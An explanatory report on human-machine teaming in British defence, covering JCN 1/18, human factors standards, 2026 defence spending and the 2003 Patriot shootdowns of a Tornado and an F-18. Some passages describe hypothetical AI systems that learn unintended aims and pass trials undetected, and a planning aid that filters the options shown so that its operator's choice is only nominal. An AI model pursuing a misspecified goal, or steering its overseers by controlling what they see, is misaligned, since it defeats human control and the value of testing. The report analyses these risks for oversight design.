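# Human-Machine Teaming in UK Defence Autonomy Research

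## What human-machine teaming means and who works on it in British defence

Human-machine teaming means designing work so that people and automated systems operate as one unit, each doing the tasks it does well. In British defence the term covers drones, uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, and headquarters software, such as programs that sort intelligence reports or draft plans. Since 2018 it has been the Ministry of Defence's main way of describing what artificial intelligence (AI) and robots are for.

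Suppose an army unit has to cross a river and wants to know whether anyone is watching the far bank. One operator at a screen supervises four small uncrewed aircraft. Each aircraft holds its own height and course, keeps clear of the other three, and marks anything on its camera that looks like a vehicle. A planning program beside the operator's map divides the bank between the aircraft, allows for their batteries and the wind, and redraws the search when one drops out. The operator chooses what to look for and how much risk to run, accepts or changes the plan, and judges whether a shape under the trees is a tank or a tractor, while a commander decides whether to fire at it.

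That unit is imaginary, but British trials have included most of its parts. According to *Robotics and autonomous systems*, a public summary by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), soldiers, aircrew and scientists spent two weeks on Salisbury Plain in 2020 with uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles from industry. Helicopter pilots controlled uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit to give troops below a better idea of their surroundings, and tank commanders used the machines to find targets among buildings. In a separate demonstration, a very small number of operators controlled more than 20 drones doing different tasks at once. Dstl gives no error rates for either event, so the summary is evidence that such teams can operate, but it contains very little evidence of how well they perform.

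*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from a British and an American think tank, uses feedback to distinguish a team from a soldier with a good tool. A gunner knows what a gun will do, and the gun produces no behaviour of its own that he has to allow for. In a team, each side changes what the other does next. The operator's rules limit the aircraft, and a target that the aircraft identifies by itself changes the operator's plan. This test is loose enough to include a car's satellite navigation, since the program reroutes when the driver misses a turn and the driver turns on its advice. The guide also uses a separate term, human-machine collaboration, for shared thinking rather than shared physical work. The Ministry mostly combines the two, which is why the planning aid counts as part of the team.

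### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Joint Concept Note 1/18 (JCN 1/18), *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), gives the UK Ministry of Defence's working definitions of automated and autonomous systems. An automated system applies prewritten rules to its sensor readings, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system can work from the intent behind an order. It perceives its surroundings, chooses among several courses of action, and does not depend on human oversight, though a human may still oversee it. People can predict its overall behaviour but perhaps not each action. For example, an aircraft that flies a fixed grid over a river is automated, while one that is ordered to find out who is watching the bank and works out for itself where to look is autonomous.

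The two are hard to keep separate. Soldiers and engineers often call a machine autonomous if it runs for a long time with little supervision, which can include even a landmine. In law and ethics, people tend to use the word only for something with its own agency, which the UK Ministry of Defence believes no machine will have in the foreseeable future. The Ministry also gives an example of a definition that was too broad. Nevada's legislators defined autonomous cars as those that use AI in place of human decisions, then swiftly repealed the law after finding that it covered anti-lock brakes and crash avoidance.

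The Ministry prefers to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, which designers can set separately for each function. Lyons et al. (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, argue that the difference is one of kind. They point out that people readily trust an autopilot with their safety, while an autonomous wingman (an uncrewed aircraft flying beside a crewed one) arouses uncertainty and fear. Fear alone can't settle the matter, since novelty would produce it too. Treating autonomy as a matter of degree also has a practical advantage, because it allows for variable autonomy, which means changing during a mission how much a system does without human direction. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American review, uses "flexible autonomy" for much the same thing. Over the river, the operator might let all four aircraft search freely and then take direct control of one to look under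 the trees.

All of this assumes narrow AI, which is designed for specific tasks. For example, a program that recognises vehicles cannot draft a supply plan unless somebody modifies it. Artificial general intelligence would do everything a human brain can do, equally well. The Ministry limited JCN 1/18 to narrow AI and wrote that the note's assumptions would no longer be valid once artificial general intelligence was close.

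Three phrases describe a person's role in a machine's decision, usually a decision to use force. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can step in.

"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" can each describe different degrees of human control. *A Foundation of Automation for Future Artificial Intelligence Strategy* includes a ten-level scale of automation drawn up by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, from a person working unaided at level 1 to a machine that has wholly replaced the person at level 10. At level 2 the machine lays out every option, and at level 5 it picks one and waits for approval. Both levels have a human in the loop, but at level 5 the person may never see the options the machine discarded.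 At level 6 the human is on the loop and has a limited time to veto before the machine goes ahead, so whether this amounts to control depends on how long the person has.

Trust is an operator's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness.

### The institutions

The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), at Shrivenham, writes the Ministry's surveys of long-term trends, its doctrine and its joint concepts, which cover the navy, army and air force together. Doctrine guides forces in operating with what they have. A concept note argues how they might fight later, out to 2035 in the case of JCN 1/18, to steer decisions about equipment, organisation and policy. Policy, such as the 2022 policy on human involvement in weapons, binds the department. JCN 1/18's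 case for teams of people and machines is not binding, but the note also includes a statement that was already policy, repeated by the Ministry in 2017, that it does not operate or plan to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

*Decision-making* (Walker and Smeddle, 2024) discusses how teams of people and machines make decisions. It was one of five information notes that DCDC released unedited to introduce the thinking behind an upcoming concept note on command and control.

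Dstl, which does the scientific work, is an executive agency, so it follows the Ministry's direction but is exempt from some departmental rules, according to its framework document (Dstl, 2025). *New Dstl chief exec appointed* (Markson, 2022) summarises its job as providing advice, research and support on science and technology to defence and security organisations. Dstl lists human-machine teaming among its capability areas, along with "consent, trust and confidence" and verification and validation, which means checking that a system behaves as its designers intended and resists attack.

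Until 2025 the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) ran open competitions, often on Dstl's behalf, in which companies bid for research money. The Ministry then merged it with three other innovation bodies into UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), which has a ring-fenced £400m a year, according to techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025). UKDI still runs competitions for Dstl, including one announced in July 2026 in Dstl's *New and novel* and funded by Dstl's Autonomy Programme. That competition offers only a little over £1m in all, with a ceiling of £60,000 on each first-stage proposal, for ideas at the earliest stage of technical maturity. Both Dstl and UKDI now belong to the National Armaments Director Group, the part of the Ministry that develops, buys and supports equipment.

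### From 2018 to the end of 2026

- May 2018: DCDC publishes JCN 1/18.
- June 2022: the Ministry sets its policy of context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets.
- 2 June 2025: the government publishes the Strategic Defence Review, a ten-year blueprint for the forces.
- 1 July 2025: UKDI replaces DASA.
- 30 June 2026: Keir Starmer's government publishes the Defence Investment Plan, which Jennings (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, describes as the means of delivering the review over the next four years.
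- Summer 2026: Andy Burnham replaces Starmer as prime minister. John Healey resigns as Defence Secretary, Dan Jarvis succeeds him, and Wes Streeting soon replaces Jarvis, as Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) recounts.
- 24 August and 22 September 2026: Burnham signs an agreement to train British military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, then announces an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026).
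- 2 December 2026: the government names Arondite, a British company, as a winner in a £180m AI procurement programme. Arondite's software will support Taskforce RAID, a new military unit for getting AI into use quickly.

Streeting was still Defence Secretary then, when the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* quoted him. Rupert Pearce has been National Armaments Director since October 2025. Dan Rodenhurst is responsible for the Ministry's AI teams. The UK Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* announced his September 2026 move to the post of chief digital and information officer. A Director General Innovation will manage both UKDI and Dstl, which have had separate heads until now.

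### What the Defence Investment Plan pays for

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) sets out £298bn for defence over four years, a headline total that the new government still uses although its predecessor produced the Plan. More than £5bn of that goes to autonomous systems by 2030. Nearly half of the £5bn is for the sea: at least £1.3bn for a fleet that mixes crewed and uncrewed vessels, and £1.1bn for autonomous minehunting. Items that pair uncrewed aircraft with crewed ones total about £770m: £300m to start work on Collaborative Combat Aircraft, autonomous jets that would fly with fighters; almost £250m for drones on the navy's carriers; and £220m for Project NYX, which is to provide up to 24 armed drones to work with the Army's Apache helicopters and other equipment.

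Spending on AI by itself is harder to estimate. The Ministry puts the cost of four AI projects at £300m in total. Taskforce RAID and Project FRONTIER, a programme of decision-support software, get £100m each; £80m goes to software for Army commanders and £20m to sifting data from underwater surveillance. In a separate table of spending on novel technology, the line for "AI and autonomy" rises from £380m in 2026/27 to £1.3bn in 2029/30, totalling about £3.6bn over the four years. That line very probably includes some of the same programmes as the £5bn for autonomous systems, so the two should not be added. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against military drones, puts spending on AI alone at over £5bn. The total depends heavily on how one counts programmes that only partly involve AI, such as the £1.8bn Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons.

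None of the priced items in the autonomy and AI lists is for human-machine teaming as such. Part of the FRONTIER money is to "drive preparedness for Transformational AI", a term the UK Ministry of Defence does not define in its chapter on AI. If it means anything close to general AI, the Ministry is now paying to prepare for the condition under which, by its own account, the assumptions of 2018 no longer hold. The Ministry has also promised a new strategic approach to AI and a policy framework for "Dependable AI". The article in War on the Rocks argues for going further, with mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use these systems, because fast investment without these measures could undermine the security it is meant to provide.

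### Three questions for every case

Somebody had to choose how to divide the work in the river scene between operator, aircraft and planning aid, even though the split looks natural. Engineers call that choice function allocation. The split in use may differ from the one on paper. For example, if the same operator has twelve aircraft instead of four, they may start approving the planning aid's proposals without reading them.

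Test results, records of failure and trials against an opponent who is trying to fool the sensors are better evidence that a machine is trustworthy than a crew's good opinion after a fortnight's exercise, which is mainly evidence about the crew. Even such tests and records do not establish how the machine will behave in a place, or against an enemy, that is new to it.

Humans and machines can diverge in competence or in goals. Competence diverges when the machine becomes better at the job than the person checking it. If the planning aid beats the operator nine times in ten, most vetoes will make the search worse, and the operator has no easy way of identifying the tenth case. Goals diverge when a system is working towards an aim its operators did not intend, because somebody specified the aim badly or because training produced a different one. If the river aircraft had been scored in training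 on the number of vehicles it reported, it might well have learned to report tractors, and improving its performance would only have increased the number of tractors it reported.

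## Human factors in British defence and the 2003 Patriot shootdown

British engineers were designing military equipment to suit its users decades before the Ministry of Defence began to write about human-machine teams. Their field, human factors, is the study of what people can perceive, remember, decide and physically do, and of how to design equipment accordingly. *Human Factors Integration (HFI)*, a presentation by two members of the Ministry's procurement staff (Anthony and Boardman, 2016), reports that the Ministry issued human factors guidance for designers of naval equipment in 1971 and a standard covering all three services in 1983.

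### From MANPRINT to Defence Standard 00-251

In the 1980s the US Army started a programme called MANPRINT, short for manpower and personnel integration, to make procurement take account of soldiers' needs and abilities. The British Army adopted it late in the decade, and the Ministry of Defence then extended it to the navy and air force and renamed it human factors integration. Harmer, Evans and Wilkinson (2000), in *Shaping the Successful Implementation of Human Factors Integration*, date the new name to 1993 and say the programme became compulsory for all defence procurement in 1997. All three worked for BAE Systems, a large defence manufacturer, and they describe the motives as largely practical. The Army was about 6,000 soldiers short, the forces spent roughly as much on people as on equipment, and the Ministry had lost its immunity from health and safety law in the mid-1980s. Engineers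 had also come to suspect that many accidents blamed on human error were caused by bad displays, thin training or jobs beyond the abilities of the people doing them.

Harmer and his co-authors thought the new name was a mistake because people confuse it with human factors engineering, which is the design work. Human factors integration is the management process that makes sure somebody does that work and that the project acts on the results. The Human Factors Integration Defence Technology Centre, a research consortium of companies and universities with Ministry funding, supported the process with a 2009 handbook on people in military systems.

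By then the standard had become unwieldy. Defence Standard 00-25, the 1983 document, became 00-250 in 2008 and ran to more than 1,000 pages, so the Ministry replaced it with Defence Standard 00-251 in 2015. The current edition is Issue 2, the Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2021), which has 90 pages. A policy document, Joint Service Publication 912, makes the process compulsory in all defence acquisition projects. Its guidance volume, the Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024), divides the subject into five domains:

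- Personnel: how many people the system needs, and with what physical and mental abilities.
- Training: what operators, maintainers and whole teams have to learn.
- Human factors engineering: displays, controls and workspaces, and the division of functions between people and machines.
- System safety and health hazards: accidents, noise, fumes, vibration and strain.
- Organisational and social: command structures, ways of working and differences of culture.

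There were six domains in 2000 and seven by 2016. The Ministry has since merged manpower with personnel, and health hazards with safety. Project staff have to consider the domains together because a change in one affects the others. For example, more automation may reduce the crew, but the smaller crew may need longer training.

### The process for one control station

If the Ministry wanted to buy the control station from which one operator supervises the four aircraft searching the river bank, its staff would work through six stages.

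1. **User need.** The command that will use the station appoints someone to look after its human side, usually as part of another job. The Ministry requires only an "awareness" level of knowledge for the post. This person goes through accident and near-miss records for earlier stations, identifies who will operate and repair the new one, and gets human requirements into the document that sets out what the forces need.
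2. **System requirements.** The team buying the station appoints its own lead, who runs workshops to find risks and records each one in a register with an owner and a planned response. Analysts break the search into tasks, estimate workload and likely errors, and propose which functions go to the operator and which to the planning aid. The team then writes requirements that a supplier could clearly fail to meet. Anthony and Boardman give "The system shall be easy to use" as a bad example. A better one names a task, a time and the conditions: a trained operator shall take direct control of one aircraft within ten seconds, at night, while the other three continue to search.
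3. **Tenders.** Each bidder submits a plan for its human factors work and states whether it complies with every requirement. The buying team scores the answers.
4. **Detailed design.** The winning supplier does the analysis and design work and assembles its evidence. A joint working group reviews the results and any risks that remain.
5. **Test and acceptance.** The supplier tests the station to an agreed plan, and Ministry staff assess the human part of the results. Testing moves from sub-systems in a laboratory, through a prototype in a realistic simulation, to a near-final version on a representative platform.
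6. **In service.** Units report problems, and Ministry staff work out how each later change to the station would affect the people using it.

The process is thorough on paper, but Anthony and Boardman reported problems in practice. Projects wrote poor human factors requirements and made most of their compromises over equipment. Users often joined too late, and projects understood their requirements best when they could no longer change much. For products bought off the shelf, staff skip the detailed design stage, because the manufacturer has already done the design and may not release the data behind it. A ready-made AI planning aid could well take this shorter route, and the Ministry might then not find out how operators and the program work together until the acceptance test.

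### Dividing the work

Researchers have argued most about one decision in stage two. The American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues proposed a way of making it in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), which compared people with the machines of the day.

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals |
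| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Reasoning from cases to general rules | Reasoning from rules to cases, including calculation |
| Exercising judgement | Doing many complex things at once |

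Some rows are out of date, most obviously long-term storage, but they would be easy to update. A more serious problem is that the list covers tasks one at a time and doesn't describe the job left to a person once the machine has taken its share. Designers who don't consider that job tend towards the "leftover" approach, automating whatever they can and giving people the rest. The UK Ministry of Defence rejects this approach in Joint Concept Note 1/18 as likely to produce cheap systems that are less resilient.

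In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial process control, described the work that automation leaves to people. Designers automate because they think the operator unreliable, then depend on that same operator for everything they could not automate. Usually this means watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and people are badly suited to both. Norman Mackworth's experiments for the RAF in the 1940s had shown that watchers lose attention within about half an hour when little happens on a display. Operators who rarely control a process by hand also lose the skill, and when they take over they have no up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge added that when designers install a machine because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person supervising it cannot check its decisions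 as it makes them. She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most investment in training, since its operators get so little practice.

Fitts's group had itself warned against assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over from them. Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), whose title plays on a nickname for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They objected to the assumption that a machine can take over one piece of human work without changing the rest. For example, once the planning aid draws the search routes over the river, the operator has the new job of working out why the program sent an aircraft north, whether it has allowed for a power line there, and how to overrule it in time. Dekker and Woods therefore wanted designers to focus less on dividing tasks and more on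 how people and machines would coordinate, which is close to what the Ministry now means by teaming.

Fitts's comparison of human and machine abilities is a sensible basis for a first division of work, which a project needs before it has anything to test. The objection to it is much stronger when a project keeps that first division unchanged. In the Ministry's process, analysts propose the division at stage two, and a complete prototype may not reach a realistic trial until years later.

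### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The US Army's Patriot air defence system has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down an RAF Tornado, ZG710, that was returning from a mission over Iraq. The shootdown killed the pilot and navigator, whom the Ministry of Defence named in *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed* (2003).

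The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The Tornado, the second of a pair, was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their display marked the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and showed it coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

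Patriot's software classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they replied to an electronic identity check. Its programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide. This made the criteria so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

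Identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a battery sends a signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically, should still have saved ZG710. Patriot's encrypted IFF equipment was working, but the aircraft did not reply. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's IFF before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The Board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most probably a power failure of a kind that might give no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery's equipment. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, though a complete power failure in the aircraft might have prevented both replies.

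The battery also lacked outside information because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without a full link to headquarters. A better picture of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the soldiers recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

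The crew had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats more than on spotting false alarms. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. But they had only one display to go on and no good way of checking it. They followed the rules of engagement for self-defence, which favoured firing, and waiting could have killed them if the symbol on the display had been right.

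The Board found eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, the planning of aircraft routes and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. On the day the summary appeared, Ivor Caplin, then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The RAF could make both changes itself, but the US controlled the software criteria, and the published recommendations on those went no further than having British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

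### Hawley's explanation

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the laboratory's study of the 2003 shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the trouble to the origin of the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. Early studies found that its software could not handle unusual cases reliably enough for use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode.

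The 1991 Gulf War made the Army very confident in automatic mode, which crews used against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the consequences, but he failed to persuade the people developing the system and its training. After the war the Army cut both the experience and the training of its crews.

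A second shootdown in 2003 shows how a safeguard can fail in the same way. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone could check again before any launch. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and he had a point, because the extra human step had created a new way to make a mistake, much as Dekker and Woods would have predicted.

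Hawley's account is partly a memoir by someone whose warning went unheeded, so it may make the shootdowns sound more inevitable than they were. The RAF Board supports the core of his account, having separately identified the training, the instruction to trust the system and the software criteria as factors. Hawley also reports that similar incidents occurred in operational tests before 2003 and again in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. By then the Army had changed its training to include cases like those of 2003 and had begun teaching crews how to question the system's classifications. But it had not lengthened the training much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert.

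Hawley does not argue for a return to manual control. A large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insist on approving each shot, and too little trust in the system may then lead to as many deaths as too much. After the F-18 was lost, the US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence. That prevented more mistakes of the same kind, but missile attacks are often over too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's view it took Patriot out of the fight. He would rather have crews learn by experience when the system is reliable, train on difficult cases instead of rote drills, and work with designers who can still change the system after trials. American procurement mostly moves in one direction, from written requirements to a nearly finished product, with most of the serious testing near the end. Anthony and Boardman found much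 the same pattern in Britain.

### What testing people and machines together can find

In human factors work, trustworthiness is a property of operators and equipment together. Anthony and Boardman reduce the whole process to whether a given group of people, with given equipment and training, can do their tasks to a set standard under agreed conditions. A radar that misidentifies one object in a hundred may be good enough for a crew with the time and information to catch the mistake, while even a better radar may not be good enough for a crew with neither.

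Examining the display alone would have revealed little wrong in Kuwait. The symbol was clear, and the crew understood it and followed their training and rules. The system's classification was wrong, and the display showed it accurately. A joint test could have exposed the error, but only if it had included a friendly aircraft with a failed IFF set flying towards a battery with poor communications. Similar incidents occurred in American operational tests, so the method seems to have worked there to some extent, but the US Army did not act on the results.

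Rare faults are harder to catch. If a crew completes 300 realistic, independent simulated engagements without firing at a friendly aircraft, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate of such errors is below about one in 100, which is far from safe in a war with thousands of flights. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean runs, and every run would need to resemble the war that the crew eventually fights.

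Joint tests are also better at showing that a team fails than at showing why. People had written the Patriot's classification criteria, so after the Tornado was lost, investigators could read them and see that they were too broad. A program that learns to recognise targets from examples has no such criteria to read. The Dstl scientists Boardman and McNeish therefore extend the older methods in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. They keep function allocation and human factors assessment, and add the choice of suitable training data, fresh assessment when separate systems are connected, and monitoring for behaviour that nobody designed. They also discuss "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and lacks the time, understanding or means to affect what happens. The Patriot crew had more than nominal control because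 they could hold their fire, but not much more, since they had only a minute to decide and one symbol on a screen to judge by.

Bainbridge's difficulty becomes more serious as machines improve. If the planning aid chooses search routes better than its operator, the two may score well in every trial even though the operator contributes nothing. A good joint score is therefore weak evidence that the operator would notice when the machine goes wrong. Testers would also have to run the machine alone, as researchers have done in chess and air combat, to find out whether the operator adds anything.

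A machine that had learned the wrong aim could pass even more easily. If the river aircraft had learned to report tractors as well as enemy vehicles, they would still do exactly what the operator wanted in a trial with only enemy vehicles on the far bank, and the testers would accept them. The fault would appear only in a trial that included tractors, and the testers would need a reason to include them. None of the five domains covers the aim a machine has learned. This hardly mattered for Patriot, because its engineers wrote the rules for classifying targets.

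## Joint Concept Note 1/18: the Ministry of Defence's case for human-machine teams

DCDC published JCN 1/18 in May 2018, fifteen years after Patriot batteries shot down the Tornado and the F-18. In the note, the Ministry of Defence cites lessons from American air defence accidents and Dstl's research on variable autonomy to argue that people protect highly automated forces against sudden and catastrophic error. Most of the note supports a more ambitious claim, that a force which combines people and machines well will beat an opponent that combines them badly.

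### The argument

DCDC spread the argument over four chapters. Put in order, it has six steps.

1. Modern conflict produces more data than people can handle. In 2018 a single sortie by a Reaper, a large uncrewed aircraft, already produced enough to fill between 20 and 40 laptops, and DCDC expected many more sensors.
2. Only machines can sort that much data in time, so forces will have to use them. An opponent who does so will find targets and act sooner.
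3. Algorithms cope badly with uncertainty and ambiguity. Outside the conditions their designers planned for, they tend to fail all at once instead of getting gradually worse.
4. People are slower and get tired, but they understand context and can improvise a workable answer to a new problem.
5. A force that gives people and machines the work each does well will therefore outperform one that relies on either alone.
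6. Rivals can get the same technology, because private companies lead its development, prices are falling and thieves can copy software for almost nothing. Lasting advantage therefore comes from combining people and machines better than the enemy does.

The argument depends most on step five, which has the least support. Having different strengths helps a team only if its human members know when to rely on the machine and when to overrule it. DCDC's main evidence that people can judge this is a 2005 chess tournament that two amateurs won using three computers.

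Step six also fits awkwardly with other parts of the note. In its first chapter, DCDC wrote that whoever gets the best AI will have a significant advantage, in the extreme case a permanent one. Later it suggested that small networks with good AI could defeat a larger force with older AI. These claims are compatible with step six if the two sides have roughly equal AI, because the better teams would then win. But DCDC also expected AI to become more unequal, with the richest buyers getting the best. A poorly integrated force with much better AI might then beat a well-integrated one, so the case for teaming is weakest against the richest opponents.

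### Which tasks go to machines

DCDC divides work between people and machines by a rule of thumb that the easier a task is to codify, the better a machine will do it. Codifiable tasks have clear rules, a clear measure of success and features that a program can recognise. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to how well a machine will do it. Accountants, insurance estimators, lawyers reviewing documents and doctors making diagnoses often earn high pay for work that computers can partly do, while waiters and people who care for the elderly are badly paid for work that is hard to automate. By this rule, an infantry assault on a building will be automated very late, because soldiers have to climb ropes, shift rubble, open doors and judge at once whether someone holding a gun is a fighter or a child who has picked it up.

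The rule helps predict whether a machine can do a task, but it is much less useful for judging whether the machine will do the task correctly. Patriot's programmers had fully codified their criteria for anti-radiation missiles, but the criteria were wrong. A clear measure of success can also mislead designers when it poorly reflects what the commander wants, as with the river aircraft that earned points for every vehicle they reported.

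Machine learning has also widened the rule's scope. Nobody can write adequate instructions for recognising a tank in a photograph, but engineers can collect thousands of labelled photographs and score a program on them. If a task counts as codified once someone can score it, the rule covers far more than accounting, and fewer jobs are reserved for people each time someone finds a way to score another.

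Applied alone, the rule would lead to the leftover approach that DCDC rejected. DCDC tried to avoid this by also considering the human's job. It made the same points as Bainbridge about monitoring and lost skills, using the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as its example. It recommended giving operators work that keeps them searching and exploring, such as looking for a known object or for anything out of place. It also recommended that their equipment track how busy they are and take over some tasks when they have too much to do, and that the Ministry keep its own understanding of any process it automates.

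This is good advice, but DCDC also expected AI to dominate observation, including the detection of anything unusual or out of place. The codification rule therefore increasingly gives machines the work that best keeps people alert, and DCDC did not say whether following the rule or keeping people alert should take priority.

### Augment, parallel, supersede

DCDC expected the abilities of military robots to grow exponentially and thought nobody could date the growth with any confidence. It did predict three overlapping phases:

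- **Augment:** machines add to existing forces without much reorganisation. Most are remotely controlled, and software does single jobs such as recognising faces.
- **Parallel:** machines work beside crewed equipment as its equals. They watch more ground for longer, deliver supplies and exchange data with one another.
- **Supersede:** cheap and capable machines make some existing equipment obsolete.

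DCDC took the pattern from naval aviation. Between the world wars, navies spent most of their money on battleships, which became faster, better armoured and longer-ranged but kept the same basic capabilities. Aircraft first scouted and spotted for the battleships' guns, then attacked alongside the battleships, and by 1941 carriers dominated war at sea. DCDC thought new machines could replace old ones directly, as when an uncrewed fighter reacts faster than any pilot, or indirectly, as when drone swarms destroy the fuel tankers that heavy tanks depend on.

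The phases describe equipment, and DCDC did not work out what the supersede phase would do to the team. If an uncrewed fighter reacts faster than a pilot can, it has taken over the pilot's part in the fight. People would still decide where to send it and under what rules, but they would have to decide before the fight began. That may well be a reasonable division of work, but it differs from the partnership in step five, in which people add something the machine lacks during the task itself.

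### Mission command for machines

Under mission command, the British forces' approach to delegation, a commander explains what to achieve and lets subordinates decide how, with more freedom when mistakes would have less serious consequences. DCDC wanted commanders to apply the same principle to machines by varying their autonomy as circumstances change. Operators could leave low-risk tasks to the machines, rely on alerts to warn them in time to step in, and focus on ambiguous work. DCDC also wanted a common pool of machines that different operators could borrow, within preset limits. For example, a watchkeeper in an operations room might, with permission, briefly point an aircraft's camera at a target for the pilot, but could not fly the aircraft. Humans would remain responsible for judging risk.

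The comparison explains how a commander should delegate, but it fits a machine subordinate less well than a human one. A good junior officer notices when orders no longer serve the commander's purpose and changes the plan. Elsewhere in the note, DCDC wrote that an automated system will have no initiative when the enemy makes an unexpected move, and mission command exists to encourage initiative. Variable autonomy lets a commander choose how much to delegate, but it can't give the machine the judgement that makes delegating to a person reasonably safe.

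Alerts have a related weakness, because a machine can only alert its operator if it detects that it is near its limits. DCDC accepted that some systems fail without warning, and that others hand over at the most stressful moment to someone who has not been following events. Patriot's software could hardly have warned its crew about the Tornado, because the aircraft met the software's criteria for a missile.

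### Trust and assurance

In paragraph 4.17 DCDC lists four factors that affect trust in a system:

- **Mechanical understanding:** people are more comfortable with a system if they understand how it works.
- **Predictability:** people are more confident if they can anticipate what a system will do, including when it has faults or receives bad data.
- **Familiarity:** people gain confidence from seeing a system work well often, because trust is "emotional as well as intellectual".
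- **Context:** people trust the same system to different degrees in different conditions, as drivers take more care on icy roads.

Each factor describes the operator's confidence, so operators could rate a system highly on all four even if it does not deserve their trust. Predictability comes closest to trustworthiness, since testers can measure how consistently a system behaves, but a system can be consistently wrong. For example, Patriot's criteria would probably have misclassified other Tornados on the same flight path. Context comes closest to calibrated trust, but it helps only if people can tell that conditions have changed. A driver can see ice, but the Patriot crew had no good way to tell that the software's criteria did not suit the approaching aircraft.

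The distinction matters in practice because DCDC expected trust and reliability to determine how confident people feel in a machine, and that confidence to determine how much autonomy they give it. It also cited research showing that operators with many machines lose trust quickly when reliability falls. This quick loss of trust is a useful safeguard against common faults, but it may not protect against rare ones, since an operator may see hundreds of successful flights, grow steadily more confident and grant more autonomy before the first serious failure.

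DCDC discussed evidence about the machine itself separately, in paragraph 4.19, as a matter of assurance. It called systems that adapt their own decisions, and whose behaviour designers cannot fully predict, inherently difficult to assure. Assuring them would require knowledge of common AI errors, effective tests, control over how the system changes, and proper standards and certification. DCDC concluded that the limits of assurance would restrict how far the forces could exploit AI. It did not propose any tests or say how reliable a machine should be before it gets more autonomy.

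In the same paragraph DCDC warned that an AI could filter information so heavily that only one rational choice remained, producing an "illusion of a human made decision". Suppose the planning aid offers three search routes over the river, two of which would drain the batteries. The operator has plenty of time, understands all three and freely picks the third, but the program made the decision when it selected what to display. An observer would find this harder to notice than a case where the operator lacks time or expertise.

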